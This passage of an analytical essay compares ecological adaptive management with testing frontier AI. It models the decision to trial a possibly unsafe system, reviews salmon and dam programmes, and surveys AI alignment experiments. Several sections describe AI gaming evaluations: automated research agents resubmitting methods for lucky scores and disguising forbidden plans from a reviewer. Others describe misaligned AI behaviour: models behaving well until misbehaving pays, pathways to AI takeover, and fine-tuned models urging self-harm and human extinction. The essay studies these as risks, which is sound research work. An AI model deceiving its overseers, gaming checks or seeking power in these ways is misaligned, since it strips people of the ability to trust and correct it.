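Let $P$ be the probability that the developer fails to catch an unsafe system in time. The expected value of the trial is

$$0.9(95) + 0.1\big[(1-P)(-15) + P(-5-L)\big] = 84 - 0.1P(L-10)$$

Holding back is worth 0, so the trial is better only if $P$ is below $840/(L-10)$. If $L$ is 2,000, about twenty times the benefit of a safe system, the limit is roughly 42 per cent, so a mediocre test would be good enough. If $L$ is 100,000, the limit falls to about 0.84 per cent, so the trial has to catch more than 99 out of 100 unsafe systems.

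Full use without a trial is worth $90 - 0.1L$, which is negative once $L$ exceeds 900. Beyond that point, the developer would hold back if it could learn nothing more. A free and perfect test would then be worth 90, because it would let the developer use the system in the nine cases out of ten in which it is safe. The test would still be worth 90 if $L$ were a million, because the developer would have avoided the disaster anyway by holding back. The expected loss from an imperfect trial, however, keeps growing in proportion to $L$.

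The trial isn't worthwhile at very low stakes either. If $L$ is 50, full use is worth 85 and a perfect trial is worth 84.

The limit also depends on how likely the system is to be unsafe in the first place, about which people disagree widely.

| Probability that the system is unsafe | Highest tolerable $P$, $L$ = 2,000 | Highest tolerable $P$, $L$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | 9.4% |
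| 10% | 42% | 0.84% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 0.08% |

Two developers could therefore agree about the quality of a test and the size of the possible disaster but still disagree about whether to run the trial.

### What determines P

A developer can fail to catch an unsafe system for several reasons. The trial itself may escalate into the disaster before anyone can stop it. The trial may stay contained but give a misleading signal, so that the system looks safe. Or the signal may be accurate and the institution may ignore it. If $e$, $m$ and $g$ are the probabilities of these failures, each given that the earlier ones have not happened, then

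$$1 - P = (1-e)(1-m)(1-g)$$

Three of the five conditions for adaptive management each keep one probability low: reversibility for $e$, reducible uncertainty for $m$, and institutional commitment for $g$. If the three probabilities are equal, each can be as high as 17 per cent when $L$ is 2,000, but only about 0.28 per cent when $L$ is 100,000. At the higher value of $L$, excellent monitoring cannot make up for a company that would ignore one serious warning in twenty, because $g$ alone would be about six times the limit for $P$.

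Room to experiment determines whether the developer can run a useful trial at a loss of around 5. Controllability affects the whole table, especially whether holding back really yields 0.

Since nobody knows $P$ exactly, the developer must estimate it. The the trial's value falls linearly as $P$ rises, so its expected value depends on the average estimate of $P$, which can be dominated by a small chance that $P$ is much higher. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent confident that $P$ is only 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its tests are fundamentally flawed and $P$ is 20 per cent. The average is about 2.1 per cent, well over the limit for $L$ = 100,000. This is one way to express the problem of structural uncertainty, which the published tests do not resolve.

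If a year of research on weaker models were certain to lower $P$ from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected value of the trial at $L$ = 100,000 would rise from $-416$ to 34. The developer should therefore hold back today and accept a loss of up to 34 in expected value from the delay and research combined.

### When holding back has a cost

Holding back may deprive patients of a treatment or leave a company without revenue. If that loss is 50, the trial has to be better than $-50$ instead of 0. At $L$ = 100,000, this raises the limit on $P$ only from 0.84 to about 1.3 per cent. For the limit to reach 10 per cent, the loss from holding back would have to exceed 900, or nine times what a safe system would yield.

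A competitor may make a bigger difference. Suppose that if our developer stops, there is a 50 per cent chance that a competitor will fully deploy an equally unsafe system, with the same harm to everyone. Stopping then no longer reliably prevents the disaster. If the competitor would also ignore the trial's results, the limit rises only to about 1.7 per cent, because catching the problem doesn't reliably prevent the disaster either. If the competitor would also stop after a clear warning, the limit rises to about 51 per cent. The argument that someone else will deploy the system anyway is therefore a weak reason to run a dangerous trial unless that competitor would act on the results.

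Some people will object that a large enough $L$ could forbid anything. If $L$ is infinite, any trial that might miss the problem is unacceptable. But so is holding back, if that carries any chance of the same disaster, so an infinite loss doesn't help anyone choose. The New Zealand court could be cautious about endangered species without facing this difficulty, because refusing a salmon farm carries no comparable risk.

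The example treats the decision as a one-off. A trial would be worth more if it also taught the developer something useful for later systems, and earlier trials could show how low $P$ is. Testers could be 95 per cent confident that $P$ is below 42 per cent if they deliberately built six unsafe systems and caught all six, but they would have to catch 356 out of 356 to be equally confident that it is below 0.84 per cent. Either result would be good evidence only if the deliberately unsafe systems resembled the real one in the ways that affect whether testers catch it.

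### The first critical try

An irreversible decision may still be one of many similar decisions, as dam removals can be. Doremus adds the example of permits to fill wetlands, where the effects of one permit can inform the decision on the next. Frontier AI companies train and release many models, but the dispute is about whether the most dangerous decision belongs to that series.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk of human extinction from AI, argued in 2022 that at some level of capability, an AI system could kill everyone if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals were not ones its developers could live with. He concluded that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at operating such a system. He accepted that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that they cannot learn from the fatal error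 itself.

The argument so far requires only that some future system, or group of systems, will be able to do irrecoverable harm. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the attempt will probably fail also requires that lessons from safe systems will not carry over well enough. He gives two main reasons to expect this. Some faults may appear only at high levels of capability. And a system that understood its situation could behave well for as long as misbehaving would get it shut down, so its good record while it was weak would be little evidence of what it would do with more power. In the terms of the example, $m$ would be high for the systems with the largest $L$.

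Yudkowsky does allow for one kind of preparation, in which researchers try to produce the later faults early, in weaker models, and practise fixing them. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee all the dangerous faults, produce them, and find remedies that still work on the stronger system. He doubts that they can do all three.

In a May 2026 essay on what he calls irretrievability, Yudkowsky tries to separate the claim that there is only one attempt from the claim that nobody can learn beforehand. His examples come mostly from engineering and war. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive new software by radio so that engineers could correct faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 a battery update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers permanently lost contact and could not send a correction. The Mars Observer probe failed in 1993, three days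 before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours had probably leaked and built up during its eleven months in space, and ground tests had not fully reproduced those conditions.

The Viking case matters for adaptive management because the fault disabled the means of correcting faults. An AI developer that relies on retraining or shutting down a system has a similar weak point if the system can interfere with either. The Mars Observer case shows the limits of transferring knowledge from earlier missions and tests to a new mission. Its engineers understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and had tested this one, but still missed something.

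These examples show that practice can fail to prepare people for a single attempt, but not how often it fails. Other space missions have succeeded on their first attempt, and one side usually wins a war, even though both may have only one chance. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes. If he is right, the comparison supports his pessimism, but his conclusion then depends more on that claim than on there being only one attempt.

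### When repeated attempts stop teaching

Iteration can fail even without a sudden jump in capability. It works only if developers notice a fault, recognise it as one, and change the design in a way that removes it. If they train away only the faults they can see, hidden ones may remain. Suppose evaluators reward a model for reports that look accurate. The model may become more accurate or better at hiding errors, and either change would raise its score. Without an independent way to check, developers could not tell which had happened, however many more rounds they ran.

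A user may also fail to ask an important question. She might ask a capable system to design a cheap power plant and get one that works perfectly, without asking whether someone could easily turn it into a weapon. No test of the plant's output would reveal the danger. Experience with weaker systems is a poor guide in such cases, however many tests it includes, because those tests never measured the relevant fault.

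This gives researchers a reason to concentrate on faults that ordinary testing would miss, since developers have commercial reasons to find and fix the others. It doesn't show that hidden faults are common.

### How many kinds of critical try are there?

In the strongest replies to Yudkowsky, critics accept that some decisions may be critical but question how likely failure is. People drive over bridges, even though they may not survive a collapse to learn from it, because they have good evidence that the bridges will hold. The first crewed moon landing succeeded after engineers and astronauts had practised its parts under similar enough conditions for the practice to be useful. These replies depend on developers finding comparable practice for AI, with lower stakes but enough in common with the critical decisions for experience to transfer. How well it transfers is an empirical question.

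People can also try to prevent a critical situation from arising. The worry is that AI will gain a decisive advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. This could happen in four ways, which leave different amounts of room for learning.

| Who would have the advantage | What would have to go wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | That system tries to take power | Keeping each system weak compared with the rest of the world |
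| Several systems acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Limiting secret communication between systems, and relying less on AI to restrain AI |
| Many systems acting separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power at about the same time | Reducing the chance that one event sets off many failures |
| Many systems acting separately over a long time | Failures accumulate faster than people correct them | Finding and correcting each failure before the next |

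Preventing any single AI system from gaining the advantage may be feasible if power stays spread across many companies, governments and other AI systems. But AI systems that people use to restrain one another may together become strong enough to take over if they cooperate. Cutting off communication between them would help prevent deliberate cooperation, but it would help less if a war or cyberattack gave many systems the same opportunity at once. Copies of one model would also share any faults its training had produced.

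The slow version comes closest to a problem that adaptive management could handle. If one system seeks power in March and another in September, people have six months to regain control and fix the cause. Each failure is serious but recoverable, and people can learn something from it about the next. When many systems fail within a few days, the first failures may be useless as warnings.

There may also be no clear moment when a system becomes critical. A takeover attempt might have a 1 per cent chance of success with one model and a 5 per cent chance with its successor. Developers may not know when a system has become dangerous, and they will often rely on a judgement that it is too weak to do serious harm. If they have no other protection, safety depends on that judgement being correct.

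### First try or last try

Another objection is that "first" is the wrong word, because the first general AI systems have turned out to be far too weak to disempower humanity, and developers have already made many attempts to align them. If one attempt eventually proves fatal, it will follow many others, so "last try" would be more accurate. People also could not take back the decision to adopt AI widely, but this is not unusual, since they could not easily take back electricity or the internet.

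The objection works against anyone who assumes that the first general system will also be the first dangerous one. But it is reassuring only if we can learn about the last attempt in the long series from the earlier ones. A thousand attempts with systems that could not have taken over may show how such systems behave when they lack the opportunity. Whether they show anything about systems that have the opportunity is the same question of transfer. The comparison with electricity doesn't settle that question either, because people could make electricity safer after accidents for as long as they remained in charge of it.

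OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that lessons from one AI system carry over to the next because progress is continuous. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, the best preparation would be to treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It later came to see the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, OpenAI reasons, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment aids safety.

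An AI system's conduct may not change gradually even if its capabilities do. Yudkowsky compares the problem to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending him ten dollars. Gradually raising the loan would expose some borrowers who are impatient or bad at judging their chances, because they would steal too early, but it would not expose one who was waiting for a sum worth stealing. OpenAI's argument holds only if AI systems resemble the borrowers who steal too early, or if developers can detect the patient ones some other way. Researchers can test parts of these conditions in the laboratory.

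The argument also depends on each step lasting long enough to learn from. Small steps a month apart may be continuous and still leave too little time to find a fault in one model before its successor is running.

OpenAI qualifies its own case by warning against assuming that current training methods will produce alignment by default, and it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also says that some future risks may be unacceptable even relative to the benefits, in which case it might test systems in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. Yudkowsky could also accept that the insights are useful but not definitive, but he and OpenAI disagree about how useful they are. The example suggests why the answer depends on the decision. A developer can tolerate a test that misses two unsafe systems in five when $L$ is 2,000, but needs more reliable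 evidence when $L$ is 100,000.

Most deployment changes risk only limited losses, and similar decisions recur within weeks, so even weak lessons can justify a trial. Releasing a model's weights is different because any problem the developer discovers afterwards is discovered too late, so nearly all the useful learning has to happen before release. When a developer moves to a more capable system, running that system may itself be dangerous. The developer then has to use evidence from weaker systems to show that the trial is safe enough to begin, and can do so only to the extent that this evidence applies to the new system.

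## How past adaptive management programmes turned out

The calculations above assume that a manager runs a trial properly and then uses the result. Ecologists have been trying to do this since the 1970s, and several have counted how often these attempts succeeded. The counts are low, but each depends on how the reviewer defined success.

### Counting attempts and counting papers

In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reviews 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in over twenty years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but only two of those had adequate controls (untreated cases for comparison) and replication (more than one trial of each treatment). In two other exercises, the planners could not find an experiment that seemed practical. The remaining 16 either ended without a visible product or stalled while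 the planners kept refining computer models.

Several models can fit the historical record equally well and still give very different predictions about a new policy. For this reason, Walters thinks an agency representative at one workshop was mistaken to hope that "real models" would eventually replace the "toy models" under discussion. For example, hatchery salmon from British Columbia have survived less well at sea since the mid-1970s. Over the same years, hatcheries released more fish, which may have crowded the ocean, and ocean conditions also changed. Because the two changes happened together, a more detailed model of those years can't easily separate their effects. Deliberately varying the hatchery releases might, though Walters estimates that this would cost $10 million to $100 million a year in lost catches.

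Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, extended the survey to more than 100 cases. He called most of them failures, meaning that nobody ever ran an experimental programme. This standard is demanding, and the duck programme would also fail it because it is passive.

Other reviewers searched journals instead. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches* (McFadden, Hiller and Tyre, 2011) sorted articles by how far the work had progressed, from general theory to a full cycle in which managers acted, monitored the outcome and used the results in their next decision. An article could reach the top category without showing that the resource had improved. *Adaptive management: where are we now?* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2012) examined papers from a single year and relied on each paper's own account of whether the method had worked. *Adaptive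 management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) looked for explicit claims to practise adaptive management, and then for published monitoring data.

| Review | Sample | What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, 1997 | 25 planning exercises | A large-scale experiment | 7, of which 2 were well designed |
| Walters, 2007 | More than 100 cases | An experimental programme in operation | A handful, with serious monitoring problems |
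| McFadden and colleagues | 96 articles from eight journals, 2000–2009 | A full cycle, or improvements to an existing programme | 13 articles |
| Rist, Campbell and Frost | 187 papers from 2009 | A report of having applied the method | 15 papers, 9 of them claiming success |
| Westgate and colleagues | 1,336 articles | A claim to practise the method, backed by data | 54 projects, 13 with published monitoring data |

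The journal searches do not give failure rates. More than half of the papers in Rist, Campbell and Frost's sample only recommended adaptive management, usually in passing, and one used the term only in its title. Papers that only recommend a method can't be counted as failed attempts to use it. It would be a mistake to conclude from Westgate's 13 documented projects among 1,336 articles that only about 1 per cent of adaptive management is real, or from the one self-reported failure among Rist's 15 applications that it rarely fails.

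On average, the 15 applications included fewer than five of the eight components of adaptive management that Rist, Campbell and Frost drew from the founding texts, such as stating rival hypotheses and repeating the cycle. Two were modelling studies with no fieldwork.

### What the counts leave out

Walters counted real attempts, so his figures are better evidence of a failure rate than the journal searches are. But he took part in all 25 of the earlier exercises and judged them by an experimental ideal he had helped to create. The favourable reports are open to the opposite bias, since most people who write up a project have worked on it. Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues (2024) reviewed 662 studies of conservation sites in 102 countries and found bias in the reported ecological outcomes that was linked to a lack of independence. They studied conservation in general, but the same bias probably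 affects reports on adaptive management.

Nobody knows how many programmes went unpublished. *Managing Science/Management Partnerships* (1998), a reply to Walters, welcomed seeing familiar problems "emerging from unpublished practice", which suggests that many failures had gone unreported. McFadden and colleagues suspect that some successes also go unreported, because managers have little interest in publishing and editors may not think routine management worth printing. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published record suggests.

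A more serious problem is that none of Rist's 15 applications measured its results against a non-adaptive alternative. Even if all nine claimed successes were real, ordinary management might have done as well, and a programme that failed might still have done better than what it replaced. The Conservation Measures Partnership, which promotes common standards for conservation projects, later searched for evidence that adaptive frameworks make projects more successful. Its *Conservation Standards Effectiveness & Impact Learning Initiative* (2021) found only limited empirical evidence.

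These reviews are therefore fairly good evidence that full adaptive management is rare, but poor evidence of how well it works when people do it. We need to look at individual programmes to see why it is rare.

### The Columbia River

Dams on the Columbia River in the Pacific Northwest produce a great deal of electricity, but they obstruct young salmon on their way to the sea. In 1984 the Northwest Power Planning Council adopted adaptive management to organise its efforts to protect the salmon. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, reports that lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act diverted those efforts in 1990, before the experiments had got very far. Lee, a social scientist, had tried to use the method himself as a decision-maker.

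Under the "water budget", dam operators on the river released more water in spring so that young salmon would travel downstream faster and predators would eat fewer of them. The policy cost more than $40 million a year in lost power. Walters found it difficult to imagine a more poorly planned experiment, because survival at sea, hatchery practice and habitat were all changing at the same time. If more salmon returned, nobody could tell whether the extra water was responsible.

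He thought the obvious remedy would have been to vary the spring flows from year to year in a planned sequence, or to alternate high flows with the old baseline in two-year blocks. Either would have made the comparison much cleaner, and using baseline flows in half the years would have roughly halved the policy's cost.

Managers could have used the dams to do this and changed the flows again the following spring, but they faced legal and political obstacles. Planned years of low flow would have been hard to defend once the law protected some of the fish, even if nobody knew whether high flows helped. Several agencies had overlapping responsibilities, and Walters observed that agency staff often feared losing credibility if they admitted uncertainty. The council had committed to adaptive management on paper, but it could not make the courts or the other agencies follow it.

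### Glen Canyon Dam

In 1996 the US Department of the Interior released a large spring flood from Glen Canyon Dam into the Grand Canyon. The dam had held back the seasonal floods that used to build beaches and clear vegetation from the banks. Scientists monitored the flood closely and could see some results, such as sediment moving and beaches forming, within days or weeks. Managers have continued to release controlled floods at intervals since then.

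By Walters's standard this was a success, because somebody ran the experiment. He hoped the publicity would show other officials that they had much to gain from dealing openly with uncertainty. Lee was more reserved, noting that the experiment was less systematic than the best work in fisheries.

Managers learned how the floods affected sand sooner than how they affected fish. Vertebrate populations usually take at least a decade or two to show their full response to a change, and the cause of the humpback chub's partial recovery remained unclear. People also disagreed about what the river should be managed for. Songbirds and peregrine falcons had flourished in the vegetation that grew after the seasonal floods stopped, and restoring the flood season could harm a popular trout fishery. Walters worried that officials would settle for floods large enough to rebuild beaches for boaters but too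 small to help native fish.

Smallmouth bass and other non-native fish have recently become more likely to pass through the dam and establish themselves, because Lake Powell, the reservoir behind it, has fallen and the water downstream has warmed. In the 2026 preprint *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine warn that institutions in this position may demand one authoritative forecast of the invasion. They would prefer managers to state competing hypotheses and decide beforehand how the evidence would change their actions. Managers still do not do this automatically, even after thirty years of floods.

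| Condition | Columbia River | Glen Canyon Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible uncertainty | Feasible with planned variation in flows, but too much changed at once | Good for sediment, slow and confounded for fish |
| Reversibility | Flows can change each year, but a lost salmon run may not return | Floods end quickly, but an established invader may not leave |
| Controllability | Strong over flows, weak over the ocean and over other agencies | Strong over releases, weak over drought and non-native fish |
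| Room to experiment | Physically ample, legally and politically narrow | Enough for occasional floods |
| Institutional commitment | Formal adoption, then diversion by litigation | Sustained, despite conflict over goals |

The two programmes had similar physical tools, and both affected fish at risk of extinction. At Glen Canyon, one department could order a flood and point to new beaches soon afterwards. On the Columbia, managers would have had to persuade many parties to accept years of deliberately varied flows before anyone learned much about salmon. Two cases can't prove this difference was decisive, but Walters saw the same pattern elsewhere. Most experiments running when he wrote had a single lead agency and a few dedicated people, while planning had floundered in the Everglades and on the upper Mississippi, where several agencies shared authority.

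### Are weak institutions to blame?

Most reviewers blame institutional problems for the failure of adaptive management programmes. In 1997 Walters blamed excessive faith in modelling, the cost and risk of experiments, self-interest, and conflicts over ecological values, and called all of these institutional in some sense. In 2007 he blamed a lack of money for monitoring, officials' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

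Johnson and Pine argue that such failures follow predictably from what agencies reward. An official who starts a bold experiment hears complaints immediately and risks embarrassment if it goes badly, while one who waits can say that more research is needed and may have changed jobs before anyone has to decide. They also argue that, over the years, agencies promote people who are good at avoiding trouble. This is plausible, and Johnson has worked on the duck programme for decades, but he and Pine argue from experience and analyse no new data.

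A larger difficulty is that almost any failure can be called "institutional". An agency that does not pay for monitoring may be short-sighted, or the thing it needs to monitor may be very expensive to observe. A fairer test is whether a willing and competent agency with a reasonable budget would have succeeded in the same place.

It probably would have done better on the Columbia, since the more informative experiment was also cheaper. California's marine reserves are a similar case. The law required an adaptive approach, and stakeholders helped choose the sites. But Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, complains of little commitment to the monitoring that would show whether any of the reserves was working. In the Northwest Forest Plan, which covers 10 million hectares, officials set some land aside specifically for adaptive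 management. After ten years, Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007), in *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems*, judged that formal steps and a commitment to monitoring had worked better than the special areas. Setting land aside for experiments helped less because nobody was required to run them.

Willingness would have helped less in California's Bay-Delta, the one application that Rist, Campbell and Frost recorded as a failure. After seven years and one management cycle, the system had changed before managers could learn how it worked. Better officials might have learned somewhat faster, but they could not have stopped the estuary from changing. Managers also struggled to find reliable indicators, and changes over a wider area undid their local progress.

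Sometimes a good institution should refuse to run an experiment. Biologists have long disputed whether fishing or the environment causes the swings in Pacific halibut numbers. According to Walters, the critical test would be to keep fishing hard while the stock declined. Refusing to run that test would not be a sign of a weak institution.

### Slow results, costly monitoring and badly chosen problems

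A programme can succeed even when results come slowly. Lee's best example is a fishery off north-west Australia, where Keith Sainsbury began designing experiments in 1988 to distinguish between four hypotheses about a declining stock. Sainsbury first calculated that the experiments could quadruple the expected value of the catch. They strongly supported one hypothesis, and regulators changed the rules. The process took about a decade. It helped that the participants could measure success by the value of the catch, whereas river managers had to weigh electricity against endangered fish.

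Delay makes weak institutions more likely to fail. Suppose a programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its budget, its legal authority or its leader. Its chance of lasting three years is 73 per cent, but this falls to 35 per cent for ten years and 12 per cent for twenty. An agency that could easily finish a trial of fertilizer on seedlings would probably not finish a trial on salmon, which takes much longer. Slow results and weak commitment are therefore parts of the same explanation for why programmes fail.

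Monitoring costs can also depend partly on which methods managers choose. Walters describes plans to train sport divers to count fish on the Great Barrier Reef, and a study in British Columbia that paid fishing-lodge owners to collect data on more than a dozen lakes. Managers mostly preferred to shrink their experiments rather than try such methods. They also tended to compare the cost of an experiment with the cost of doing nothing, although without the experiment a court might force an expensive decision on them. On the Hudson River, environmental groups wanted power companies to build cooling towers costing as much as $1 billion, to stop the plants' water intakes from killing fish larvae. At that price, a 10 per cent chance of having to build the towers is an expected cost of $100 million. An experiment to find out whether they were necessary would have cost several million dollars a year.

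The last common explanation for failure is that agencies chose the wrong problems, which the Gregory criteria are meant to prevent. Johnson and Pine partly agree. They want agencies to give written answers to screening questions similar to the Interior Department's before calling a programme adaptive, and they expect this to eliminate most programmes that are adaptive in name only. The reviews do not test that prediction. Testing it would require scoring many problems before work began and then seeing which programmes succeeded, because in hindsight any problem looks like a bad choice if its programme failed.

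Rist, Campbell and Frost doubt the institutional explanation because rigid agencies can hinder any kind of management. They found no reports of costs or stakeholders as obstacles in the 15 applications they studied. They think the hardest problems specific to adaptive management are time lags, scale and finding reliable indicators. But their sample included only programmes that had started, so it would have missed any that costs or opponents stopped at the planning stage. Walters counted plans, so he saw many programmes that never started.

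These findings are compatible if they are read as explaining failures at different stages. Weak commitment and divided authority best explain why so few plans became experiments. Among programmes that did start, slow or ambiguous evidence was often the more serious obstacle.

### How heavily each condition should weigh

Institutional commitment should be close to a strict requirement. It has to last at least until the results arrive, so an institution may have enough for a six-month trial but far too little for a ten-year one. A formal policy is weak evidence of commitment, as the Columbia programme and the California reserves show. Money already set aside for monitoring is better evidence, as is a written rule about what will change if the results are bad.

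Reducible uncertainty should count about as much, and it should be judged by comparing how fast managers learn with how fast the system changes. Waiting longer does not help once the evidence arrives too late to use, as it did in the Bay-Delta.

Control can be partial, as it is in the duck programme and Glen Canyon. Having several bodies that can each block or disrupt a trial seems to do more harm, because then nobody can promise that the trial will continue long enough to be informative.

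Deliberate experiments matter less than Walters's definition implies. McFadden and colleagues compared two schools of adaptive management. One emphasises experiments and detailed models of the whole ecosystem, while the other uses simpler models built around a particular decision and does not require experiments. Five of 46 articles from the experimental school reached the top category, compared with seven of 23 from the decision school. The numbers are small, and simpler projects may be easier to finish and publish. Still, the results are consistent with the duck programme, whose managers learned from ordinary seasons because they had written down rival predictions. Managers need some variation in what they do, but it doesn't have to come from a formal experiment.

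Past programmes provide the least evidence about reversibility. Managers rarely attempted adaptive management where one wrong step could destroy the whole system, so the scarcity of such failures in the record should not reassure us. The importance of this condition has to be judged by the size of the possible loss, as in the worked example, not by how often ecologists have complained about it.

Walters regarded irreversible actions as a worse problem than having only one system to manage. He advised looking for a reversible action that could stand in for the irreversible one. On the Hudson, power companies could synchronise their reactors' refuelling shutdowns so that the number of larvae killed would rise and fall over a two-year cycle. If young fish were no more plentiful after the years when fewer larvae were killed, the cooling towers might not be worth building. This method assumes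 that fish respond to a temporary drop in larval deaths much as they would to a permanent one. Researchers who test weaker AI models to learn about stronger ones rely on a similar assumption.

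## Laboratory experiments on AI models

Managers on the Columbia River could not tell whether extra water helped young salmon, because the ocean, the hatcheries and the habitat were changing at the same time. AI researchers can mostly avoid this problem. A model is a file, so they can make identical copies, assign them at random to different kinds of training, and attribute any difference in behavior to the training. They can also save an earlier version, called a checkpoint, and return to it if the training goes wrong. Many results arrive within hours or days.

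Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used these advantages well in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They gave eight publicly available models extra training (fine-tuning) on each of thirteen datasets that make models misbehave. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control copies on the same prompts with acceptable answers, keeping every other setting the same, including the random seed that fixes the chance elements of training. The design implies about 200 trained copies, with far better controls than most of the river and coastal experiments that Walters reviewed. They limited replication by training each model only once on each dataset, but anyone with enough computing power could repeat the work.

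Researchers can therefore experiment extensively when the subject is a model. How much uncertainty they can remove depends on whether they already know which fault to look for.

### Correcting known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct faults in other models. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The models to be corrected were small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

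For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and reasons, which it could not revise once it had a score. These papers are close to the written hypothesis that adaptive management requires, although the agents did not have to predict a score.

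Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the original model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) and $s$ is its score after training. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score, so its $c$ is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would score zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each fault, they also hid one benchmark from the agents.

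For all ten faults, the leading method improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held for almost every fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. A developer who monitors a fault with a single test may therefore improve the test result without fixing the fault.

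The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was biased in the agents' favour, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a trial, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For adaptive management, the agents' speed matters more than whether they beat the researchers. They tested 1,601 methods in all, whereas the salmon trial that Gregory and colleagues imagined would need more than a decade to compare a few water flows.

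Thirty-nine of the 1,601 runs involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Only one of the cheating runs reached the top three for its fault, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the result may not hold for agents that do.

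Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a frontier model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The checkpoint had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten chosen faults, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

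All of this depends on having a benchmark for the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults may not have one, and that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take far longer than half an hour. They worry that progress on alignment will then fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Poor feedback can also produce false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which research by AI agents looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people notice. This is more dangerous than finding no way to align the next system, because a developer can recognise that failure and stop. In the worked example above, undetected errors would raise $m$, the probability that a contained trial gives a misleading signal. Running more of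 the same research would not reduce $m$, because each new result could contain the same error.

### A fault that nobody was looking for

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. As Domingues and colleagues recount, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. They had expected training a model on a narrow task to change little outside that task.

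In a control experiment, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misconduct largely disappeared. Both copies of the model had learned from the same flaws, so the flaws alone could not explain the misconduct.

This is a clear case of structural uncertainty. The duck managers could shift their confidence among four models because they had written down all four. Probably no developer had written down the hypothesis that training on insecure code would make a model hostile to people, and without it no monitoring scheme would have included the relevant questions.

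Once Betley and colleagues had found the effect, other researchers could study it quickly. They reproduced it in many model families and with stranger training data, including aesthetic preferences and individually harmless facts. They also proposed competing explanations. Fine-tuning might strengthen a harmful persona the model had already learned, the model might pick up the intent implied by the data, or the effect might be a by-product of training.

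*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports experiments that help to separate these explanations. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers identified a small set of directions in these activations that seemed to carry the persona, and that existed before any fine-tuning. They then intervened in three ways:

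| Intervention | Rate of broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on harmful data without interfering | 27.7% |
| Remove the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove the same directions from the training corrections instead | 26.6% |
| Add the directions to a model that had no fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

If the misconduct were only a by-product of the corrections that training makes to the model, blocking the corrections in those directions should have reduced it. Blocking them made almost no difference, but removing the persona from the activations prevented the misconduct. The researchers had chosen interventions for which the rival hypotheses predict different results, as active adaptive management recommends, though river managers can rarely separate hypotheses so clearly.

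Developers may be able to anticipate some of the damage from fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

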